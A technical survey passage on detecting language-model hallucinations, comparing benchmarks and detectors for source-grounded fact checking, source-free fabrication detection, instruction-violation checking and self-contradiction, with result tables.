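*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a set of summaries with human labels, uses the label "benign" for information that is not in the source but that a reader would accept as true or sensible. Counting these additions as errors can change how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest hallucination rate of ten models when only unwanted errors counted, but tied for seventh when benign and questionable ones counted too.

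In one news article, a betting company deletes an offensive tweet and a spokesperson explains, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." A summary reports that the company apologized. OpenAI's o3-mini accepted this claim, but Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) classed the example as ambiguous in *Verifying the Verifiers* because the statement may or may not be an apology.

When a document gives 1000.3 and an answer rounds it to 1000, whether the difference matters depends on the context. Seo and colleagues found 16 such items. OpenAI's o1 accepted all 16, and MiniCheck-7B accepted only 5. Hobbs and Hinson found that strictly matching the numbers in a claim against those in the source caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones.

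Detecting a real paper cited for something it doesn't say takes two checks. Searching a library catalogue shows that the paper exists, but only comparing the claim with the paper's text shows whether the paper supports it. Hobbs and Hinson made a similar mistake themselves when they sent out an AI-drafted message that credited a lawyer with a court decision he had written about but never litigated. The lawyer and the decision were both real, so looking up their names would not have revealed the error.

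### LLM-AggreFact, then and now

MiniCheck (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, the standard benchmark for checking answers against a source. It combines 11 human-labelled datasets, including news summaries, meeting summaries, long answers to questions and Wikipedia sentences with their citations. Each item pairs a document with a claim, labelled by whether the document supports it. A detector's score is the unweighted average of its balanced accuracy on the 11 datasets. Claims that the document contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention are both labelled "unsupported", so the score doesn't show which of the two a detector handles better. A true claim also counts as unsupported if the document doesn't mention it.

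In 2024, small classifiers did surprisingly well on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck was about as accurate as GPT-4. MiniCheck-7B then took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, ahead of much larger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Checking the whole benchmark could cost $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model.

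Decision models have since overtaken it. They held the top five places on November 15, 2026, with averages between 78.5% and 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which their company sells, scored 79.51%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.5% to 80.5%. That interval covers all five leaders, so their order means little. The system checks each claim with two decision models and, for about four claims in five, a frontier language model as well. It counts evidence against a claim only when two of these models agree.

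The errors differ more than the averages. Hobbs and Hinson compared the system with its three component models on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Detector | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier language model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

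*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports the same pattern on 495 claims. Jev and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same balanced accuracy, 73.3% and 73.8%, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 14.1%. A shop that mainly wants to avoid showing customers invented fees should therefore compare detectors by the share of fabrications they miss. It could also require a higher probability of support before accepting a claim, though this would cause more false alarms.

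### Classifiers and judges on summaries

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran classifiers and judges on four sets of summaries. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy when it judged a whole summary at once.

| Detector | Older news summaries | RAGTruth summaries | Meeting summaries | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
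| AlignScore-large | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

The two judges usually scored higher, though MiniCheck-7B came close on the older news summaries and beat o3-mini on meetings. Splitting summaries into separate claims helped some small classifiers on FaithBench, raising HHEM-2.1-Open from 52.6% to 66.7% and AlignScore from 50.3% to 62.8%. But splitting lowered MiniCheck-7B's average over the four datasets from 73.5% to 71.2%.

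Combining a judge with an entailment classifier may also help when the judge is a small open-weight model. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing amounts of factual error to answers and measured how closely each method's scores tracked the increase. Plain judges generally did worse than the alternatives, which included a language model paired with an entailment classifier.

Bao and colleagues made FaithBench deliberately hard by taking summaries by ten language models and keeping the passages on which five popular detectors disagreed most often. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists, then marked the errors in 660 summaries. They often disagreed at first and agreed more only after discussion. Of the 12 detectors tested, the best, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%.

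That figure is a poor measure of accuracy in ordinary use. Whenever detectors disagree about a summary, at least one of them is wrong, so selecting summaries this way guarantees low scores for some of the detectors used to select them. MiniCheck was not one of those detectors, but its three versions still scored only 50.5% to 55.0%. Scores also depend on how cases are labeled and which are included. Bao and colleagues counted questionable cases as hallucinations, while Tamber and colleagues left out both questionable and benign cases, which probably explains some of the higher scores in their table.

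In Tamber and colleagues' tests, the best result for a judge without examples was 68.8%, from o3-mini with a different prompt. The model reached 84.0% when they showed it nine other summaries of the same article, marked by human annotators. Few deployments have nine annotated answers for every source, but an organization that answers thousands of questions from one policy page could reasonably create them.

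### HalluMix

Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025), in *HalluMix*, wanted a benchmark with more varied tasks. They converted existing datasets into 6,500 items, half of them hallucinated:

1. From NLI datasets, they took each hypothesis as an answer. Entailed hypotheses became faithful answers, and neutral or contradictory ones became hallucinations.
2. From summarization datasets, they took human-written summaries as faithful and paired some with unrelated documents to make hallucinations.
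3. From question answering datasets, they took the correct answers as faithful and made false ones in several ways, such as substituting another date or number from the same passage.
4. They cut the sources into chunks, shuffled them and added ten irrelevant chunks to the faithful items only. This avoided giving a hallucinated answer accidental support.

Two of these choices make the benchmark less realistic. A summary of the wrong document is much easier to recognize than a good summary with one invented amount. Also, only faithful answers come with extra source chunks, so a detector can use the length of the source as a clue to the label.

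| Detector | Accuracy overall | Recall | Short sentence pairs (RTE) | Government report summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | 82.1% | 93.2% | 90.0% | 59.7% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 80.8% | 94.4% | 96.6% | 50.9% |
| Patronus Lynx 8B | 80.8% | 91.9% | 74.6% | 94.3% |
| Ragas Faithfulness | 78.7% | 95.0% | 87.0% | 70.3% |
| Azure Groundedness | 78.4% | 79.5% | 85.2% | 50.0% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 74.9% | 83.6% | 67.8% | 91.5% |
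| Vertex AI Grounding | 72.7% | 91.5% | 81.8% | 88.2% |

Emery and colleagues work for Quotient AI, whose product came first by 1.3 points. The last two columns are more informative than the overall ranking. Quotient's detector and MiniCheck-7B check one sentence at a time, and they flagged nearly everything on long summaries. Emery and colleagues attribute this to isolated sentences losing their context. The scoring rule probably contributed too, because a single flagged sentence failed the whole summary. Lynx and HHEM check the whole answer at once and did far better on long summaries than on short pairs.

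### Removing bad labels changes the ranking

Seo and colleagues tested how much benchmark scores depend on faulty labels. They drew 1,749 items from LLM-AggreFact's 11 datasets and three others, and had four language models judge each one. Where a model disagreed with the human label and its reasoning passed three automated checks, two people reviewed the item. Of the 344 items reviewed, 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the model was clearly wrong on only 68.

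They then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous items and scored nine other detectors again. These were the top five before the cleaning:

| Detector | Macro-F1 before | Rank | Macro-F1 after | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0% | 1 | 86.0% | 1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4% | 2 | 81.2% | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7% | 3 | 85.4% | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8% | 4 | 82.9% | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7% | 5 | 81.7% | 4 |

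Every score rose, and the three reasoning models overtook MiniCheck-7B. The procedure may exaggerate these changes somewhat, because people reviewed an item only if a large language model flagged its label as wrong. A wrong label that none of the four models flagged stayed in place, even if MiniCheck classified the item correctly. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but other large models probably make some of the same mistakes.

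MiniCheck-7B did poorly on CoverBench, where a claim may require combining several facts or reading a table, and label errors don't explain this. Its macro-F1 was 59.3%, compared with 75.1% for o1 with nine worked examples in its prompt. Adding 25,200 synthetic examples of multi-step reasoning to another small model's training data raised its CoverBench score from 58.5% to 66.0%. Worked examples also helped 11 of the 12 language models. GPT-4o, for instance, improved from 83.3% to 87.3% on the cleaned items.

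Seo and colleagues filtered out vague statements before finding that 9.1% of items were ambiguous and 6.7% were mislabeled, so these figures are not estimates for the full benchmarks. The corrections were concentrated in particular datasets. The number of unsupported items fell from 47 to 21 in their sample from AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, and from 50 to 29 in their sample from ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions. No leading system on LLM-AggreFact exceeds 61% on ExpertQA, and faulty labels may be one reason. Hobbs and Hinson's largest lead was on AggreFact-CNN, which has only 57 unsupported claims. I would give that lead little weight because faulty labels may also have affected it. Godbole and Jia (2025) also warn in *Verify with Caution* that inaccurate or ambiguous labels could affect their analysis of LLM-AggreFact.

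### Finding a source for an answer that has none

When an answer comes without a source, the most direct method is to look for one:

1. Split the answer into claims and rewrite each so that it makes sense alone.
2. Search the web, a database or a document collection for relevant passages.
3. Have a fact-checking classifier or a judge compare each claim with what the search found.
4. Flag claims that the evidence contradicts, and mark those without evidence as unverified.

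Rewriting matters because a search for "Employees have 52 days to accept" can't succeed without the employer's name. The last step separates contradicted claims from unverified ones because a failed search doesn't prove that the model invented something. The document may be missing from the index, or the query may have been poor.

Checking an answer against evidence works very well when the evidence is good. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to choose between two scientists who fitted a description. Given both scientists' full profiles, MiniCheck detected wrong choices with an AUROC of 0.987 by comparing their support for each candidate. A real search would rarely return such complete evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same approach was no better than chance (AUROC 0.506).

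### Agreement among repeated answers

A less resource-intensive way to detect fabrication is to ask the model the same question again. Its answers should agree if it has learned the fact and differ if it is fabricating. Suppose a user asks when a little-known chemist was born and the model answers "1931". Five more answers, sampled with some randomness, are 1931, 1931, 1928, 1935 and 1940.

SelfCheckGPT compares the original answer with each sample. In one version, an entailment classifier checks whether each sample contradicts the answer, and the score is the share that do. Here, three of the five samples contradict it, so the score is 0.6.

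Semantic entropy sorts the samples into groups with the same meaning, again using an entailment classifier. "She was born in 1931" and "Her birth year was 1931" belong together because each entails the other. If p(c) is the share of samples in group c, then

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

The four groups have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so H is 1.33. It would be 1.61 if all five samples differed and 0 if all agreed. Some versions also use the probability the model assigned to each sample.

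Suppose that the model learned the wrong year in training and answers "1931" every time. No sample contradicts the original answer, so SelfCheckGPT gives 0. All the samples fall into one group, so semantic entropy is also 0. A correct answer that the model gives every time gets the same two scores. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because both methods measure only how consistent the answers are.

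### Matching the detector to the cause

Tong and colleagues divide errors by cause and argue that each type needs a different detector. They sorted Llama-3.1-8B's errors by testing separately whether the model had learned the relevant fact and by generating answers repeatedly.

| Cause of the error | Share on TriviaQA | Share on GSM8K | Detector that should suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned something false | 47.6% | 7.2% | Outside evidence |
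| The model doesn't know and guesses | 37.4% | 21.0% | Repeated samples, internal signals or outside evidence |
| The model knows, but something in the question misleads it | 11.2% | 47.1% | Removing keywords |
| The model's reasoning varies between attempts | 2.4% | 20.0% | Repeated samples or internal signals |

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the largest group is therefore the one that sampling methods are worst at catching.

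Keyword removal is Tong and colleagues' own method. In their example, a model has to choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but did not play with the All-Stars. Clapton played with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton, perhaps because its training data linked him more strongly with the record label. The detector removes the most influential keyword, measures how the model's preference changes, and repeats the test for the remaining keywords. Removing a keyword that misled the model tends to bring out the correct answer, while removing the key evidence for an answer that was already correct tends to leave the model undecided.

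| Detector | AUROC on TriviaQA | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword removal | 0.949 | 0.747 |
| Best detector using internal signals | 0.873 | 0.806 |
| MiniCheck with evidence (better of two versions) | 0.823 | 0.558 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.747 | 0.790 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.708 | 0.503 |

These results only partly fit the theory. Under the theory, outside evidence should do best on TriviaQA, where nearly half of the errors came from false knowledge. Keyword removal clearly did best instead, although it targets a cause behind only 11% of the errors, possibly because Tong and colleagues trained their detector on labelled answers, while SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy had no such training. Keyword removal also requires many passes through the model and an alternative answer to compare with the model's own.

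### OpenHalDet

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of methods that need no source. It covers 16 detectors, 17 datasets and four main models, and tests all detectors on the same generated answers. The detectors fall into three families by what they need from the model that wrote the answer: only its text, its token probabilities, or its hidden states (the numbers it computes internally). Operators of closed models usually can't use hidden states.

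The table gives the AUROC of six detectors on answers by Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own wording. SAPLMA and PRISM are classifiers trained on hidden states.

| Detector | Needs | Question answering | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model states its confidence | Text | 0.685 | 0.612 | 0.559 |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | Text, repeated samples | 0.737 | 0.713 | 0.644 |
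| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.760 | 0.708 | 0.644 |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, repeated samples | 0.625 | 0.513 | 0.521 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.810 | 0.780 | 0.666 |
| PRISM | Hidden states | 0.820 | 0.802 | 0.677 |

Perplexity matched or beat SelfCheckGPT on two of the three tasks and requires no extra generated answers, so it is a sensible baseline for anyone with access to token probabilities. On summaries, no detector reached 0.70 with any of the four models.

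No family of detectors performed best in every case. With Llama-3.2-3B, the three family averages were within 0.6 points of each other. The best individual detectors used hidden states, but they had an advantage. SAPLMA was trained on labelled answers from the same dataset as the test answers. When Tong and colleagues trained it on questions about scientists and tested it on athletes, musicians and buildings, its AUROC was only 0.612.

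GPT-4o-mini labeled each answer in OpenHalDet by comparing it with reference answers, so some labels will be wrong. The benchmark also counts faulty code and wrong arithmetic as hallucinations, so its overall averages cover more than fabrication.

### Small models on a device

Most published results come from models that are too large to run on a phone. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four detectors on two three-billion-parameter models compressed to four bits per parameter. Each model answered 200 TriviaQA questions without a source. The token-margin detector uses the model's token probabilities, and the word-overlap detector measures how much wording the answer shares with five further samples.

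| Detector | AUROC, Llama-3.2-3B (95% interval) | AUROC, Qwen2.5-3B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Token margin | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |

Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts" between the models, with a rank correlation of −0.80, but they have too little data to support this. Llama answered 12 questions correctly and Qwen 5, so each AUROC depends on a handful of correct answers, and the intervals overlap widely. With only four detectors, two random rankings would disagree at least this much one time in six. It is safer to conclude that the study found no clear winner on either model, and that simple word overlap was competitive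 with methods that also need an entailment classifier.

All four detectors were close to chance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with AUROCs from 0.46 to 0.59. This was probably because the automatic labels were inaccurate. About 60% of the answers were labeled correct, while published accuracy for models of this size is below 30%.

For a model that gets 94% or more of such questions wrong, the choice among these detectors matters little, because flagging every answer would be right nearly every time. Giving the model a source to answer from would probably help users more than choosing a better detector.

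## Detecting instruction violations

An answer can break an instruction without containing a false statement. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the question "What is the capital of France?" to be translated into Spanish. A model that replies "The capital of France is Paris" has stated a fact correctly but has not translated the question.

Their survey classes this as a faithfulness hallucination because the answer departs from something the user supplied, in this case an instruction rather than a document. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) defines unfaithfulness just as broadly, to include any answer that violates at least one instruction in the query. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, treats "instruction hallucination" as a separate category that includes wrong formats, ignored length limits and unanswered parts of a question.

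In their proposal for a unified definition of hallucination, Liu and colleagues argue against counting instruction violations as hallucinations, because an answer with one sentence too many shows no false belief about the world. The remedies also differ, since a clearer policy page may stop a model from inventing a fee but won't make it keep to a sentence limit.

### Types of requirement

| Type | Examples | How to check it |
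|---|---|---|
| Code can check it | At most two sentences; valid JSON; includes the word "refund" | A short program |
| It needs judgement | Friendly tone; suitable for a child; stays on the subject of orders | A judge or a person |
| It applies only under a condition | If the customer asks for a person, give the phone number | First the condition, then the action |

Conditional requirements overlap with the other two types, since either the condition or the action may need judgement. An answer complies automatically when the condition doesn't hold. For example, if a phone number is required only in certain cases, a detector that ignores the condition would flag every reply without one.

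*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which made code-checked requirements a standard test. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of requirement, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. GPT-4 met 83.6% of the individual requirements but met every requirement in only 76.9% of the prompts.

Even these checks make mistakes. A program that splits text at full stops counts three sentences in "Orders over approx. $50 ship free. Others cost $5." In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", but the model puts the words in bold, and the formatting marks make an exact text comparison fail. The researchers therefore added a loose score, which passes an answer if any of eight versions of it complies, including versions without bold marks or without the first line. This raised GPT-4's score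 on individual requirements to 85.4%. The loose score can also miss real violations, because deleting the first line may bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

Later benchmarks cover a wider range of requirements. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes IFBench, which has 58 types of requirement and a program to check each one, and FollowBench, which uses a judge for requirements that code can't check. Most code-checked benchmarks are in English, but *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) adds rules that account for differences between Chinese and English.

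Some requirements that involve counting aren't easy to check with code. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a request for ten titles of no more than eight words each. A program can easily count the words, but it first has to find the titles, which the model may have surrounded with comments. One solution is to have a language model extract the titles and a program count the words.

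### When the system prompt and the user disagree

A deployed assistant usually has a system prompt from its operator as well as the user's message, and the two can conflict. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, but the user asks why Algiers is the best place for a vacation and requests at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The benchmark gives the system prompt priority, so the one-sentence answer is correct. Gemini 3 Flash chose it, but GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 chose the answer that followed the user's instructions.

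On a group of instructions with many such conflicts, 14 of 16 judges tended to rank the wrong answer higher. Their prompt may be part of the reason, since it told them to choose the assistant that "follows the user's instructions better" and didn't mention which instructions take priority. An operator can avoid this by deciding in advance which of its rules a user may override. For example, the shop might let its assistant give a longer answer on request but never promise a refund.

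### Why entailment classifiers fail

An entailment classifier's score doesn't measure whether a reply follows an instruction such as "Answer in at most two sentences." The instruction is a command, so it is neither true nor false and can't support or contradict a reply. The classifier should therefore label both "Yes, you have to pay a fee" and a ten-sentence reply as neutral.

A developer can try rewriting the requirement as a statement, with the answer as the premise and "The answer has at most two sentences" as the hypothesis. The statement can be true or false, but it describes the form of the premise, while hypotheses in NLI training data mostly describe the same events as the premise. For example, the reply "I'll keep this to two sentences. A fee applies. You cancelled on day 45." has three sentences, but its wording supports the hypothesis, so a classifier could easily label the pair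 as entailment.

| Requirement | Hypothesis | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| State that a fee applies | "A fee applies." | Works, because the requirement is about content |
| Use at most two sentences | "The answer has at most two sentences." | Fails, because the classifier would have to count |
| Be friendly | "The answer is friendly." | Unreliable, because friendly answers rarely describe themselves as friendly |
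| Don't mention other shops | "The answer does not mention other shops." | Fails, because silence about other shops looks neutral |
| If the customer asks for a person, give the phone number | "The answer gives the phone number." | Works only if another check has shown that the customer asked |

Rewriting therefore helps mainly with required content. For the rest, a detector needs code or a judge.

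### Extracting, routing and combining

The usual method is to turn the prompt into a checklist:

1. Extract every requirement that applies to the current answer, from the system prompt, earlier messages and the latest request. Each item should contain one requirement and make sense by itself.
2. Resolve conflicts, and write any condition into its item.
3. Send each item to code if a program can decide it, and otherwise to a judge.
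4. Report a violation if any applicable item fails, and name the item.

Suppose the shop's system prompt also asks for politeness and requires the phone number when a customer wants to speak to a person. For the three-sentence answer about the fee, the checklist might look like this:

| Requirement | Checked by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At most two sentences | Code | Fail (three) |
| Answers the customer's question | Judge | Pass |
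| Polite | Judge | Pass |
| Gives the phone number if the customer asks for a person | Judge for the condition, code for the number | Does not apply |

The first step, listing the requirements, deserves the most care. If the list omits a requirement, no later check can catch its violation, and an invented requirement can cause a false alarm on every answer. Wen and colleagues had people correct lists that a language model had drafted. They warned these reviewers about requirements left over from earlier messages and about bad paraphrases, such as "unordered list" for "ordered list". A company whose system prompt rarely changes can have a person list that prompt's requirements just once.

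The judge's criterion also needs to specify what doesn't count as a violation. In their study of decision models, Liu and colleagues did not require answers to satisfy optional preferences, and they counted a factual error only if it broke an explicit instruction. Wen and colleagues required their judge to explain each verdict before giving it and to accept any length from 90% to 110% of the target, so 108 words would satisfy a request for "around 100 words".

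*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) routes requirements in much the same way. Programs check formatting, vocabulary and syntax, and GPT-4o-mini scores requirements about meaning, business rules and law, one at a time. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human annotators was 0.82. Checking several items in one request is cheaper, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that it reduces accuracy somewhat.

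### Small errors add up

Suppose a checklist has 10 items, and each check wrongly fails 3% of compliant answers, independently of the others. A compliant answer passes all ten with probability 0.97¹⁰ = 0.74, so the detector flags 26% of compliant answers.

| Checks, each with a 3% false-positive rate | Compliant answers flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 46% |

The ten checks may not be independent. If each wrongly fails 3% of answers, the combined rate ranges from 3%, when they all wrongly fail the same answers, to 30%, when their errors never overlap. To keep the combined rate at 5% with ten independent checks, each could wrongly fail only about 0.5% of answers.

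This is a strong reason to use code wherever possible. If programs handle six of the ten items without error, the four remaining checks flag 11% of compliant answers instead of 26%.

Another option is to have a second judge confirm every failure. If the two judges' errors were independent, each check's false-positive rate would drop to 0.09%, and the total to 0.9%. But if each judge catches 70% of violations, both would catch only 49% of them. Since judges often make the same mistakes, both drops would probably be smaller in practice.

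### How well judges detect violations

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, an early test of judges. It has 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong answer is often more polished. For many of these, the researchers had a weaker model answer the real instruction and took the wrong answer from a stronger model, or a person, responding to a similar instruction.

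With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly in 73.1% of the adversarial pairs. Adding general rules, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first, raised this to 80.8%. Asking GPT-4 to reason before choosing then lowered its score to 76.6%, because the reasoning often favoured the polished answer. The best prompt, which reached 82.8%, included the rules and also had GPT-4 write its own criteria and a reference answer. Two experts agreed on 95% of a sample. More recent models have mostly closed the gap with people on this test. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash reached 88.7% on the adversarial pairs.

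Choosing the better of two answers is easier than finding every violation in a single answer. IF-RewardBench tests both skills. Its 842 instructions average 5.4 requirements each and include 202 from longer conversations and 247 with system prompts. Sixteen models, from small open ones to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the answers. All the answers to each instruction came from one model, so that a judge couldn't choose between them by favoring one model's style.

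The original benchmark's programs labelled the answers where such programs existed. Otherwise, two of 22 trained students independently judged whether each answer met each requirement. An inspector reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the other cases. The students initially agreed 92% of the time (kappa 0.67). In a later check, annotators agreed with the final labels 95% of the time (kappa 0.87).

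| Judge | F1, requirements met | F1, requirements violated | Ranking agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.848 | 0.282 | 0.230 |

The last column is Kendall's correlation between the judge's ranking of answers and the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The first column overstates how good every judge is, because the answers met 74.6% of the requirements. A judge that passed everything would have an F1 of roughly 0.85 in that column, about the same as Qwen3-8B. The second column is the one that matters for a detector, and even people reached only 0.744 on it.

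Judges did best on requirements about numbers and format, which code can often check. They did worst on style and on "situation" requirements, such as playing a given character. These requirements also had the largest gap between judges and people. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict may not suit them. Conditional requirements and sequences of tasks were harder to judge than single requirements or simple combinations. Accuracy also fell when instructions had more requirements and when stronger models wrote the answers.

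The results support using a checklist. When the models compared whole answers without one, ranking agreement fell from 0.422 to 0.270 for GLM-4.6 and from 0.572 to 0.513 for Gemini 3 Flash. People had corrected these checklists, so automatic ones would probably help less. Reasoning also helped GLM-4.6, whose agreement fell to 0.284 without it. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised the model's agreement to 0.484, and using nine brought no further gain. Liu and colleagues found that the best decision model trailed GPT-6 Sol by about eight points of balanced accuracy on the benchmark's English answers.

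### Policies in deployed assistants

Companies often give an assistant a long policy document that applies across a whole conversation. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 318 simulated conversations with airline, healthcare and insurance assistants. The guidelines, expanded from those of real companies, include universal rules, step-by-step workflows and conditional rules. To create violations, the researchers secretly gave the assistant altered guidelines. They searched for alterations that a judge model failed to notice, so ordinary violations are probably easier to detect.

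The table gives the results for healthcare. A verdict on a compliant turn counts as correct only if the judge also identifies the guideline that governs the turn, so the errors in the first column are not all false alarms.

| Judge | Compliant turns correct | Violations caught | Conversations entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.4% | 94.8% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 77.7% | 28.4% |
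| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.3% | 90.4% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3% | 26.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 87.1% | 88.7% | 45.7% |

In the last column, small errors add up over an average of about 17 turns. Fine-tuning on 1,400 airline examples made a small model competitive with much larger ones, even in healthcare. However, the same procedure generated the model's training and test conversations, so it might do less well on real ones.

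GPT-5's most common mistake was to apply the wrong guideline. It also flagged some compliant turns and missed some violations. In one insurance conversation, it flagged the assistant for not asking whether the customer preferred email or text message, although the customer had already asked for documents by email and the assistant had requested the address. In airline conversations, it sometimes failed to flag an assistant that kept talking when the guideline required a transfer to a person.

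Detecting a violation can require checking the order of events as well as the wording. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice assistants, counts it as a violation if an assistant skips a required identity check or cancels a booking without first disclosing a fee that its policy requires it to mention. Under its criteria, judges should not invent disclosure requirements. A detector given only the final reply, "Your booking is cancelled", can't determine whether the assistant mentioned the fee first, so it needs the whole conversation and a log of the assistant's actions.

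## Detecting self-contradiction

Two statements that cannot both be true, such as "A fee applies" and "You owe nothing", are a self-contradiction only if the model asserts both and they concern the same thing at the same time. Many pairs look contradictory but don't meet these conditions:

| Text | Why it is consistent |
|---|---|
| "The fee is $15. Sorry, that was wrong: the policy gives no amount." | The second sentence corrects the first |
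| "Cancelling was free until March. It now costs $15." | The statements are about different times |
| "Cancelling in the first 30 days is free. After that, there is a fee." | The statements have different scopes |
| "Some customers think that the shop charges no fee. It does charge one." | The first sentence reports an opinion |

A simple test is to look for one situation in which both statements are true. Both sentences in the second row are true if the shop changed its policy in March, so they don't contradict each other.

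Disagreement between separate answers to the same question is also not self-contradiction. If a chatbot tells one customer that refunds take three days and another that they take ten, each reply is consistent by itself, although the disagreement is a sign of fabrication. Early research used the term more loosely. Mündler and colleagues (2023) had a model write a text and then write an alternative to each sentence in the same context. For ChatGPT, 17.7% of sentences contradicted their alternative. A user would have seen only one of the two, so this figure doesn't measure contradictions within the text.

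### Where contradictions occur

The two statements may be ordinary sentences in one answer, or a reasoning step and a final answer, as in "The refund is $50 minus a $6 fee. You will receive $46." A detector has to do the subtraction to catch this contradiction. In a conversation, the statements may be several turns apart, and the customer may have supplied new facts in between.

Some contradictions appear only when three statements are combined:

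1. "You cancelled on day 45."
2. "The shop charges a fee on every order cancelled after 30 days."
3. "You owe no fee."

Any two of these statements can be true together. For example, the second and third are both true for a customer who cancelled on day 10. But the three cannot all be true, so a detector that only checks pairs will pass this answer even if it judges every pair correctly.

*Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) tested a similar case with three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. ChatGPT rated the consistency of each pair. It sometimes gave the first and third claims a lower rating because it detected that one was a condition for applying the other. Those two claims don't conflict, so the lower rating was wrong for the pair, although it was a useful clue.

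### Comparing every pair

The obvious way to use an entailment classifier here is to give it every pair of sentences in the answer. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, a set of measures for step-by-step reasoning, did this with reasoning steps. Their self-consistency score is

1 − max p(contradiction | step i, step j)

where the maximum is over all pairs of steps. One pair that the classifier considers contradictory is enough to give the whole text a low score.

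An answer with n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of sentences. A 40-sentence answer therefore has 780 pairs, which take 780 runs, or 1,560 if the classifier checks both orders. Faujdar and Kadvani measured a speed of about four inputs a second on a laptop. At that speed, 780 runs would take more than three minutes, though single sentences are shorter than the inputs they used and should run faster.

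False alarms are a bigger problem than speed. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags each consistent pair with probability 1%, independently of the others. A consistent answer of 40 sentences contains 780 pairs, so it passes with probability 0.99⁷⁸⁰, or about 0.0004, and the detector flags more than 99.9% of such answers.

| Sentences | Pairs | Sound answers flagged at 1% per pair | Rate per pair that would flag 5% of sound answers |
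|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 45 | 36% | 0.11% |
| 20 | 190 | 85% | 0.027% |
| 40 | 780 | 99.96% | 0.0066% |

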